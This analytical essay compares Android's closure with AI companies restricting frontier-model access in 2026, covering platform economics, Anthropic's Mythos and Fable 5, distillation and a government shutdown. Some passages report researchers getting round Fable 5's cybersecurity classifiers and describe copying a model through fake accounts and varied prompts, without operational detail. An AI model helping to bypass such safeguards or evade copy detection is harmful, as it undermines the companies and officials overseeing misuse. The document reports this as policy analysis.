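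Google's explanation of how verification would work is more convincing than its statistics. Google describes a common scam in Southeast Asia, in which a caller claims that the victim's bank account is in danger and coaches them to install a "verification app". The app reads the victim's notifications, including the bank's login codes, and the caller empties the account. If Google blocks the app, the scammers can release another under a new name with almost no effort, but with verification they would also need a new identity.

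### How much an identity check can stop

Verification should work best against criminals who need many accounts. Lev said that criminals on the Play store create thousands or even hundreds of thousands of them. At $25 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $250,000, and the criminals would also need 10,000 identities that pass Google's checks.

A telephone scam may need only one app at a time. Suppose a gang pays $500 for a stolen identity, registers an app for $25 and takes $2,000 from each of twenty victims before Google blocks the app. In this invented example, the gang spends $525 to steal $40,000. Verification would stop such a gang only if Google found the app much sooner or made identities much harder to obtain.

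The advanced flow for installing unregistered apps includes a 24-hour wait, which is a sensible defence against scam callers who rely on panic because it gives the victim time to ring the bank or a relative. The flow also requires restarting the phone, which cuts off the call and any remote access. But if the scammers have registered their app, the victim doesn't go through the advanced flow, and the app installs normally unless Play Protect or another safeguard catches it.

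Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, similarly argues that malware authors can register, while independent developers and dissidents often can't, and that Play Protect already scans apps for malware without identifying their developers. heise's *F-Droid* reports that F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, also pointed to malicious apps repeatedly found in the Play store.

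These objections show that verification is not enough by itself, but it can still help. Scanners miss some new malware, and linking apps to their developer lets Google act against all of a developer's apps after catching one. The campaign calls the security argument a "smokescreen", which overstates the evidence. Google earns fees from Play store sales and could benefit if installing apps from other sources became less convenient, but it also added a way around the rule when users asked for one.

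### F-Droid and the cost of registering

Google reports that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide. Popular apps make up most installations, so the rest could include thousands of small apps. Many of their developers are unpaid volunteers.

F-Droid has a particular problem because of how it distributes apps. It traditionally reviews an app's public source code, builds the app and signs it with its own key, as It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* explains. The same app can therefore have two signatures under one package name, F-Droid's and the developer's.

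When versions of an app share a name but are signed with different keys, Google's rules favour the key with more than half of all known installations. If F-Droid's version had 1,000 installations and the developer's own version had 100, F-Droid would have priority to register the name. The developer would need a different name or an exception from Google. But F-Droid does not want to take over the identities of other people's apps, and it says it can't force volunteers to register with Google. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* reports that F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux warned the rule would create a "choke point" and could end F-Droid "as we know it today".

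F-Droid can partly adapt, and it increasingly publishes apps with the developer's own signature after building the app itself and checking that its build matches the developer's. *Release Signing*, by the open-source app project FMD, explains that this method leaves developers responsible for their signing keys. It cites an estimate from IzzyOnDroid, another independent store, that roughly 5% of Android developers lose them. A developer who has lost an app's key can't use it to register the app's existing package name. Google has published a guide for apps in open-source stores and lets stores handle registrations on a developer's behalf, but the developer must verify their identity first.

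F-Droid's warning is weaker now that Google has promised the advanced flow. Users who complete it can keep installing unregistered apps, so F-Droid should still be able to serve them. But it may lose newcomers who want only one app and give up when they have to wait 24 hours. Keep Android Open is therefore wrong that the rule has "no opt-out", but it has a point that the procedure is a deterrent. Keverenge reported a poll of Android Authority's readers in which 82% called the procedure overkill or said it made Android less open. Those readers are mostly enthusiasts, who have more reason than most people to sideload apps.

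For some developers, registering is risky as well as time-consuming. The developer of an app for protesters may not want to give Google a name that a government could later demand. Google says its process for responding to government requests won't change, but that may not reassure someone who has never had to identify themselves before. The developer can stay unregistered, but then every protester must complete the advanced flow to install the app.

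Keep Android Open also objects that Google could tighten or remove the advanced flow at any time without releasing a new version of Android. Google has given no sign of planning this, but it can update the system through Play Services, so people who install unregistered apps depend on Google keeping the option. They could switch to a fork such as GrapheneOS, since the rule covers only certified devices, but their banking apps might not work because the phone would fail Play Integrity checks.

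## The view that openness ends once a platform has won

Many critics of Google see the same pattern in its treatment of phone makers and app developers. A company with a new platform needs other firms more than they need it, so it offers them generous terms. The firms that join build products, skills and customer relationships that work only on that platform. Leaving becomes hard, and the owner can then tighten its terms without losing many firms. The owner's incentives change as the platform grows, so this can happen without anyone at the company planning it or acting in bad faith.

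In Controlplane Labs' essay *Android Was Open Until It Won*, the software founder Greg Herbster accepts that Google could defend each of its changes separately but objects to the direction they share. He compares Google with Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp, which tightened the licences on their open-source products because cloud providers were reselling their work. Herbster sees no similar threat to Google, since nobody has beaten Android with a fork of it, and concludes that Google is consolidating its position rather than defending it.

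But Google is partly responsible for the lack of a successful fork, because its agreements deterred phone makers from building devices for Amazon's version of Android. So some of Google's moves to close Android were defensive, even if the threat from forks never grew large.

A run of restrictions after a platform has won also doesn't prove that winning caused them. The economic theory of platforms helps here because it describes when an owner gains from opening or closing a platform, though its best-known texts explain opening better than closing.

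### Why a company gives software away

The usual starting point is *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software. It begins with a textbook fact about complements: when flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. A company therefore benefits when its product's complements are cheap. Complements are cheapest when they are commoditised, meaning that many firms sell interchangeable versions. Spolsky's rule is that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements".

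Microsoft followed this rule when it licensed its operating system to IBM without giving IBM exclusive rights. It could then sell the same system to Compaq and the other companies that copied IBM's PC. Competition among these companies drove down PC prices, so people bought more PCs, and nearly every one needed Microsoft's software. Netscape similarly gave away its web browser to sell the software that runs websites.

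Phones are a complement to Google's search advertising. Suppose Google earns $20 from advertising over the life of each Android phone and makers sell 100 million phones, so Google earns $2 billion. If it charged makers $10 per phone for Android and sales fell to 60 million, it would earn $30 per phone but only $1.8 billion in total. Google would therefore earn more in this example by giving Android away.

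This reasoning gives Google no motive to start charging later. More phones still mean more searches, and Google still licenses the AOSP code for free. But it needs the searches on those phones to go to Google. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the website gwern.net, develops Spolsky's rule in this direction. It describes companies that dominate one layer of a product and encourage so much competition in the neighbouring layers that no rival can take control there. A company using this strategy can open one layer and close another at the same time, without waiting until it has won.

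Under this rule, an AI company's interest in openness depends on how it makes money. If it profits from selling access to a model, it wants many cheap applications built on that model, because they are complements. If it profits from its own coding assistant, other coding assistants are substitutes, and selling their makers its best model helps its competitors. A company that moves from selling access to selling applications therefore has a new reason to restrict access, whether or not its platform has won.

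### Openness as a concession

In *How open is open enough* (2003), the business professor Joel West studied Apple, IBM and Sun, three companies that had built their businesses on closed platforms and later turned to open-source software. He describes a tension between adoption and appropriability, the owner's ability to keep some of the value its platform creates. Sharing more with others helps a platform spread but leaves the owner with less.

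West found that these firms preferred closed platforms whenever they could sustain them, because closed platforms were harder to imitate and had better margins. They opened their platforms under pressure, especially from Microsoft. IBM did not want the era of closed platforms to end while it led the industry, but West argues that it preferred an operating system that nobody controlled to one that Microsoft controlled. Google similarly feared a phone market run by Microsoft or Apple.

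If companies open up because they are weak, they should be able to close again once they are strong. That inference supports the critics' view, but the three companies West studied were moving from closed to open. West also warned that the findings might not apply to newcomers with no earlier platform to build on. Google was such a newcomer when it entered the phone market.

The companies also found ways to open up without giving everything away. Apple published the base of Mac OS X, under the name Darwin, but kept about three-quarters of the system closed, including the graphical interface. Sun published all of the Java source code but required royalties from anyone who redistributed it commercially, and compatibility tests to prevent forks. West calls Apple's approach "opening parts" and Sun's "partly open". Google combined the two, keeping Play Services closed and using contracts to impose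 the kind of compatibility rule that Sun had put in its licence. An AI company can open parts by publishing only the weights of its smaller models, or be partly open by publishing weights under a licence that restricts competitors.

The drawback of both methods is that a company gets less outside help when it shares less. Darwin alone was of little use to ordinary computer users, and the independent project that maintained a version of it had only 48 identifiable contributors by December 2002.

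The IBM PC is the clearest case in West's paper of a company that opened a platform, won the market and then failed to close it. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other companies soon made compatible computers that ran the same programs, and IBM spent billions of dollars over the next decade trying to regain its lead with its own technology. It failed because Intel and Microsoft owned the parts that other companies couldn't easily replace. Winning the market lets an owner close a platform only if it also controls such a part, as Google did with the Play Store and Play Services.

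Eisenmann and colleagues expect mature platforms to converge on a mix of open and closed roles, with central control over the technology and several companies serving the users. They argue that platforms tend to end up this way whether they began under one company's control or were shared by several. Android fits this well, since Google controls the technology and many makers sell the phones. But the same forces should push a fully closed platform to let more companies in, so the theory is a poor basis for predicting that every successful platform will keep closing.

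### How much to give away, and for how long

The nearest thing to a mathematical version of the critics' claim is in Parker and Van Alstyne (2018), in *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control*. As in their earlier paper, the owner gives developers a share σ of a platform worth V. The developers' output in the first period is

y₁ = k(σV)^α

where k measures how well developers can reuse what they receive. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of the platform produces less than the one before. Users value each unit of output at v, and the owner takes half of the developers' revenue. When the second period's output is no larger than the first's, the owner makes the most profit by choosing

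σV = (αvk/2)^(1/(1−α))

The left side is the amount of value the owner gives away. V does not appear on the right, so the best amount stays the same as the platform becomes more valuable, and it shrinks as a share of the whole. For example, if α is ½, k is 1 and v is 40, the best amount to give away is 100. The owner then opens half of a platform worth 200 and a tenth of one worth 1,000.

This supports the idea that success makes a platform less open, but only in a limited sense. The owner in the example takes nothing back from developers; it gives them 100 in both cases and keeps all the additional value. Success may also make applications more valuable, which is a reason to open further. If v doubled to 80 while the platform's value rose from 200 to 1,000, the owner would give away 400, and the share given away would fall only from 50% to 40%.

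Parker and Van Alstyne also assume that the owner offers developers a single take-it-or-leave-it contract at the start. The critics describe an owner that attracts developers on one set of terms and later imposes another. To explain that, the theory would need to include the cost of leaving.

The paper also asks how long developers should keep their innovations before the owner builds them into the platform. If the owner waits, it collects royalties for longer. If it absorbs an innovation sooner and shares it, all developers can build on it. When second-period output y₂ is larger than y₁, the owner's profit is highest at

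δ = ½(1 − y₁/y₂)

where δ is the present value of a dollar received once developers' exclusive rights end. At a discount rate of 20% a year, developers should keep their innovations for about seven years if output doubles between the periods, and about four years if it grows tenfold. If output doesn't grow, the owner should never absorb them. Immediate absorption is never the most profitable choice, because developers who expected it would have nothing to sell.

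Microsoft absorbed web browsing, encryption and streaming media into Windows and then gave other developers interfaces to them. Parker and Van Alstyne suggest judging such behaviour by whether the owner passes on what it has absorbed to other developers. They also find that developers can benefit from a controlling owner. Each developer would like to use everyone else's code while keeping its own closed, so none shares unless an owner makes them. If α is ½, the paper's formula implies that four developers are enough for all of them to gain from compulsory sharing.

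Google Play Services only partly meets the same standard. All app developers can use its maps and messaging functions, but companies that make Android forks can't. An AI company that copied a customer's product and sold the copy only as its own application would do worse, since no other developer could build on it.

### Boudreau's study of handheld computers

A platform owner might have to give up control to get outside innovation. Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) examined this using data on 21 handheld computing systems, the forerunners of smartphones, from 1990 to 2004. Boudreau distinguished between two ways of opening a system. An owner can grant access, letting independent companies build devices for the system. It can also give up some control over the system itself, so that outsiders have a say in how it develops.

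Boudreau compared these policies with the rate at which new devices appeared. Giving independent hardware companies more access made new devices appear up to five times as fast, depending on how much access the owner gave and how it carried out the policy. Giving up control as well increased the rate further, but the effect was about a tenth as large. If a closed system had four new devices a year, more access could raise that to twenty at the top of the range, and giving up control might add one or two more.

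The study suggests that an owner can get most of the benefit of openness while keeping the power to change the terms later. Google planned something close to this in 2005 and 2006, so much of what looks like Google closing Android after it won was Google using powers it had kept from the start. Boudreau's later study of the same industry, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, found that most successful owners also opened their systems to outside developers while continuing to coordinate the whole system.

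These results are limited evidence about what happens when owners close their platforms. Boudreau counted new devices, not the owners' profits, and owners may have opened their systems when other companies were already keen to join. The study also measured the effect of granting access, and innovation may not fall by the same amount when an owner withdraws it, because companies that have already invested in a platform may carry on under worse terms.

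### People who expect the same of AI

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made an early version of the argument about AI in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and a related 2024 article in Nature. They argued that publishing a model lets people inspect and reuse it but does little to spread power, because a few large companies control the computing power and data needed to build such models and the means of reaching customers. Those companies can even gain from openness. Google created TensorFlow and Meta created PyTorch, both free toolkits for building AI models, and what developers build with them fits easily into the companies' own systems.

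This argument is closer to Spolsky's than to the view that openness ends once a platform has won. A company that profits from computing power or advertising may never need to close the models it gives away. The three also wrote before Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American ones. That competition weakens their argument about who can build a strong model, though running such models still takes a lot of computing power.

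Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more direct prediction in April 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's* quotes Casado's prediction that soon "only the model creators have access to the most powerful models", while everyone else gets smaller models distilled from them. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, which buys models from Anthropic and makes a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Casado therefore has a close view of the problem, but also a financial interest in persuading people that it is serious.

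Casado's prediction had not come true by November 2026. Anthropic was selling the public the same model that underlies the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards, rather than a smaller copy. But Casado gave no date, and Anthropic's engineers used the model before customers could.

Alex Kantrowitz reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in his newsletter Big Technology in July 2026. He writes that the leading companies have lost their comfortable lead. Given Chinese open-weight models and heavy spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX, he counts perhaps five to seven companies at or near the frontier. As models become more alike, the price of access falls, and more of the profit goes to whoever sells the best products built on them. A company that is slightly ahead might therefore keep its best model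 to itself and use it to build products that others can't match.

Kantrowitz thinks a company with a long lead would sell access at a high price. On this point, the argument differs from the critics' account of Android.

| The company's position | If closure follows victory | If Kantrowitz is right |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead over rivals | Tightens access, since customers can't leave | Sells its best model at a high price |
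| Narrow lead | Stays open to win customers | May keep its best model for its own products |
| No lead | Stays open | Competes mainly on products |

If a company restricted its best model just as its rivals were catching up, that would therefore be evidence for Kantrowitz's view and against the Android comparison, even though both imply that access will eventually shrink. Commentators who cite any new restriction as a repeat of Android miss this difference in timing.

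Kantrowitz calls the scenario unlikely and concedes that it would probably destroy most of a company's income from selling access, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that week and said everyone should have the technology.

### When withholding the best model pays

A simple model shows what these predictions depend on. It is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of A each year from selling access. If it kept its best model for its own products and sold only older ones, those products would earn an extra G. But some customers would leave, taking a share s of the access profit with them. Withholding pays if

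G > sA

With A at $10 billion and G at $3 billion, the company breaks even when s is 30%. If customers responsible for 40% of the access profit leave, the company gains $3 billion but loses $4 billion, which leaves it $1 billion worse off. If that share is only 10%, it ends up $2 billion better off.

Google doesn't sell access to Android, so A here stands for its profit from phones that carry its services. Suppose that in 2009 A was $1 billion and a restriction on phone makers would have brought Google another $200 million. If half of the business had moved to Symbian or Microsoft, Google would have lost $300 million overall. Suppose that in a later year A is $10 billion and a similar restriction brings in $2 billion. By then, a phone maker that leaves has to sell phones without most of the apps its customers use, so perhaps only 5% of the business leaves, and Google gains $1.5 billion overall.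 If half of the business could still have left, Google would have lost $3 billion.

The critics' view is most persuasive here. Google's profits grew, but closure became profitable because s fell. The model fits the growth of Play Services better than the anti-fragmentation agreements, which Google introduced before Android had won. Phone makers signed those agreements early, perhaps because no other free system had comparable backing. An owner can impose strict terms without having locked anyone in if the alternatives are bad enough.

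Both A and G are likely to shrink for an AI company whose rivals are catching up. Suppose A and G start at the same $10 billion and $3 billion, and withholding would lose the company 20% of its access profit, leaving a net gain of $1 billion. A and G then both halve as rivals improve. The break-even point is still 30%, but s rises to 50% because customers now have better models to switch to. Withholding would now bring in $1.5 billion and cost $2.5 billion.

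Kantrowitz's argument works if competition reduces the profit from access much more than the profit from products. If A fell to $2 billion while G fell only to $1.5 billion, the company could lose half its access profit and still gain $500 million overall. Profits could fall this unevenly if customers chose models mainly on price but stayed loyal to applications. This is less likely if rivals with similar models can quickly build similar applications.

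A narrow lead also tends to be short, and the formula ignores time. If the lead lasts L years and departing customers stay away for T years, withholding pays only if

G × L > s × A × T

Withholding looked best in the case where the company loses only 10% of its access profit. Even then, if rivals match the model after six months, the company gains $1.5 billion from its products but loses $3 billion if the customers who left stay away for three years. Kantrowitz's strategy therefore depends on products that keep their users after rivals catch up.

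Outsiders can't yet put real numbers into these formulas. In *Will Anthropic and OpenAI Stop Selling Their Most Advanced AI to Businesses?*, a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Long Yue (2026) cites total revenue of about $11.5 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, which doesn't show how much profit comes from access. Long also reports that Anthropic would risk a large antitrust investigation if it used its position to hold back competitors. That risk would reduce the value of G.

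### What would have to be true of AI

For AI to follow Android's path, customers must find it hard to change models. Even a small obstacle can matter. Spolsky kept using another browser out of habit, because of a single keyboard shortcut, although Mozilla's was free and had every feature Spolsky wanted. But a hard drive could move from an IBM computer to a Dell and work immediately. A business that has written its instructions, tests and security checks around one AI model is somewhere between these two cases. If it can switch in a week, s will be high and the model's owner will have little power over it. Customers can also prepare before an owner closes anything. Long reports that Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have started training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI.

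The owner must also have products that would earn much more with exclusive use of its best model. There is good evidence that AI companies can build successful products. The Decoder reports that Claude Code overtook both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue. But Anthropic was selling its models to competitors at the time, so this shows that its products can succeed without exclusive use of them. It doesn't show how much more those products would earn if competitors had to use worse models.

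Finally, the alternatives must be weak. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding company Amp and buys models from Anthropic, told The Information that a model company could "push around and stomp their customers" if it were the only winner. By Kantrowitz's count, though, there are several strong competitors. While that lasts, openness can help a company win business. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that platforms may use their degree of openness to set themselves apart from competitors. An AI company could do this by guaranteeing customers its newest model on the day its own products get it. That guarantee would be more valuable if a rival withheld its best model.

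## The view that access tightens to prevent misuse, copying and shortages

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government limited access to AI models, and none gave market power as the reason. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) can help criminals break into computer systems. Competitors can train their own models on its answers. Each answer also uses scarce computing power.

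People who accept these reasons think the resemblance to Android is superficial. Android's published code couldn't attack a bank, forks took only what Google had chosen to give away, and an extra copy cost Google almost nothing. Google later gave a security reason for verifying app developers, but Android had led the phone market for years by then. AI companies, by contrast, have restricted their strongest models while still competing for customers.

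If these are the real reasons, access should tighten when danger, copying or shortages get worse and loosen when they ease, whether or not a company has won its market.

### Misuse, Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered a general release too risky. It gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could assess its abilities and strengthen their own defences, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This invitation-only programme is called Project Glasswing. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power in opposing a plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. By early June, about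 200 firms still gained access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. OpenAI set up a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

The argument for releasing a model to partners first is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws. If a software company needs six weeks to fix a flaw the model finds and get the update to customers, a criminal who receives the model on the same day has six weeks to use the flaw. A two-month head start for the company would remove that opportunity.

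Anthropic could instead give everyone the model and block dangerous requests, as it did with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The safeguards that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

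A filter that blocks more harmful requests can also block many more harmless ones. Suppose users send ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A narrow filter blocks 900 of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A wider filter blocks 990 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. The wider filter therefore stops 90 more harmful requests but refuses about 90,000 more harmless ones.

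The filter is hard to get right because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. Glasswing avoids this problem by checking who is asking. But whoever chooses the partners also decides which companies get the best model first, and large companies have benefited from that choice.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not just using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Its Glasswing partners included Google, one of its main rivals. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, a policy that put some customers off. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of it, according to Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese-language article on how AI companies are guarding against one another.

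### Copying a model through its answers

Developing a frontier model is expensive, but anyone with an account can collect its answers and use them to train another model, a process called distillation. AI companies argue that this lets a competitor acquire much of a model's ability without paying for the research, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models.

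Anthropic made the largest accusation so far in a letter to US senators, according to a Reuters report relayed by Huxiu. It alleged that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. No court has tested the allegation.

The figures also help explain why a company can't fully prevent distillation. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which is normal for a programmer. If each exchange cost five cents, the whole collection would have cost about $1.4 million, a small sum for a company building a large AI model. Anthropic can limit accounts, check identities and look for patterns across accounts, but a patient copier can use more accounts and vary the prompts.

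Companies also have legitimate reasons to collect a competitor's answers. Huxiu cites a Wired report that a Meta contractor had hundreds of workers pose as minors, question rival chatbots and copy the replies into spreadsheets. Meta called this standard safety testing. A chatbot's owner sees only the questions, so it may not be able to tell a safety test from the collection of training data.

Limits on access can therefore make distillation slower and more expensive, but only selling no access at all would prevent it completely. This makes copying a more worrying reason for closure than misuse. A model becomes less dangerous to release once defenders have repaired the flaws it finds, but a company will always have rivals who want to copy its best model. In addition, the harm that the company wants to prevent is partly competition.

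### A shortage of computing power

Around March 2026, Google limited how much Gemini capacity Meta could buy. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted more than Google could supply and that the shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Other Google customers also received less than they wanted, though they were less affected. Meta told its employees to use tokens more efficiently.

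The shortage was real. Huxiu cites estimates that the largest technology companies would invest $600 billion to $635 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, and that memory chip prices had risen about sixfold in a year.

A shortage explains why customers as a group get less than they want, but not how much each one gets. Google could have raised prices until demand fell, cut every customer's allocation by the same percentage or served some customers first. Meta's order was unusually large, which may be the only reason Google didn't fill it. But Meta also competes with Google in AI and advertising, so Google had less reason to regret delaying Meta's projects than another customer's.

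### The shutdown of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had alarmed officials and helped prompt the order, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

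Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

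*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that companies might be using Fable without realising it, because a sales system or coding tool could send requests to it automatically. Switching to another model might keep a product running, but the company would first have to check that the replacement worked and that it could still keep its promises to customers.

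The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no ability unique to its new models, since less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws in its tests. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter in which more than 100 security professionals warned that the order took a good tool away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

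On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off at first. That order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted safeguards to prevent misuse by millions of unknown ones.

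OpenAI announced the same day that, for the time being, only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the limit at the administration's request, though it said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

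The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted routine programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

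| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Small group of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | Approved customers |
| 9 July | General public | Approved US organisations | General public |

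Beyond repairing one weakness, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Federal vetting after June

In mid-July, CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new frontier models before the public (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. Quartz (2026) added that companies would need approval through a new government programme called Gold Eagle before bringing partners into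 a launch. A White House official denied this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts could be partly true. The administration may only have made requests, but it had just shown that it could shut down a company's best product on a Friday evening. After that, a company may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to let the government test their models before release in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order was meant to make this testing more systematic. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models were powerful enough for review. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before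 releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

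Secrecy made the process hard to defend. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that it favoured the large companies that had seen the rules. A company that knows what reviewers look for can prepare months in advance, while a smaller competitor has to guess. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that the administration had also not explained how its programme worked to companies hoping to become "trusted partners".

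On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

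The independence of the government's own testers has also come into question. CAISI (now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name) is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

### How to tell protection from self-interest

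A company can have a sincere reason for limiting access and also profit from the limit. Anthropic has good grounds to stop distillation and would gain customers if competitors' models were worse. A company that warns about its model's dangerous abilities also advertises how capable the model is. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes an observer who thinks the leading AI companies have good reasons for alarm but "also have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". The plausibility of a reason is therefore weak evidence that it led to the limit, and the way a company or government applies the limit is better evidence.

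A limit imposed because of a risk should end once someone has dealt with the risk. By this standard, the June order looks like protection, because the government lifted it within three weeks, after Anthropic had improved the safeguard. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to the public less than two weeks after its restricted launch. Google's anti-fragmentation agreements, by contrast, stayed in force for years and covered phones that posed no risk to Google's apps. But if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the June order had little risk to remove, and the government also got promises of early access to future models.

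Mythos is harder to judge because Anthropic still limits it to approved organisations. The restriction is reasonable while the model can do unusual damage. If freely available models match its cybersecurity skills and Anthropic still keeps it from most customers, safety will be a much weaker explanation for the restriction.

The limit should also apply to the company's own products. In June, Fable 5 disappeared from Anthropic's chatbot and its coding assistant, Claude Code, as well as from the API that competitors use, so Anthropic gained no lead over them. The model returned to all three on the same day, though customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. The order did not cover Anthropic's American staff, who could legally have kept using both models internally.

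The August framework would be fairer here. If a developer does restrict its own staff during the government's review, it can't spend that month building products with a model that its customers don't have. Checking whether Google limited itself as well as its customers would also help settle the case of Google and Meta. If Google was 10% short of computing power and cut both its own products and its customers by about 10%, the shortage would explain the limit. But if its own products got everything they needed and Meta got half, Google would have used the shortage to put itself first.

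This test is less informative about the government, which had no competing product. Earlier in the year, though, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over military uses of Claude. The June order also did not cover GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, although Anthropic found that they could do the same things as Fable 5. Both facts fit a political motive. But two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain everything the administration did.

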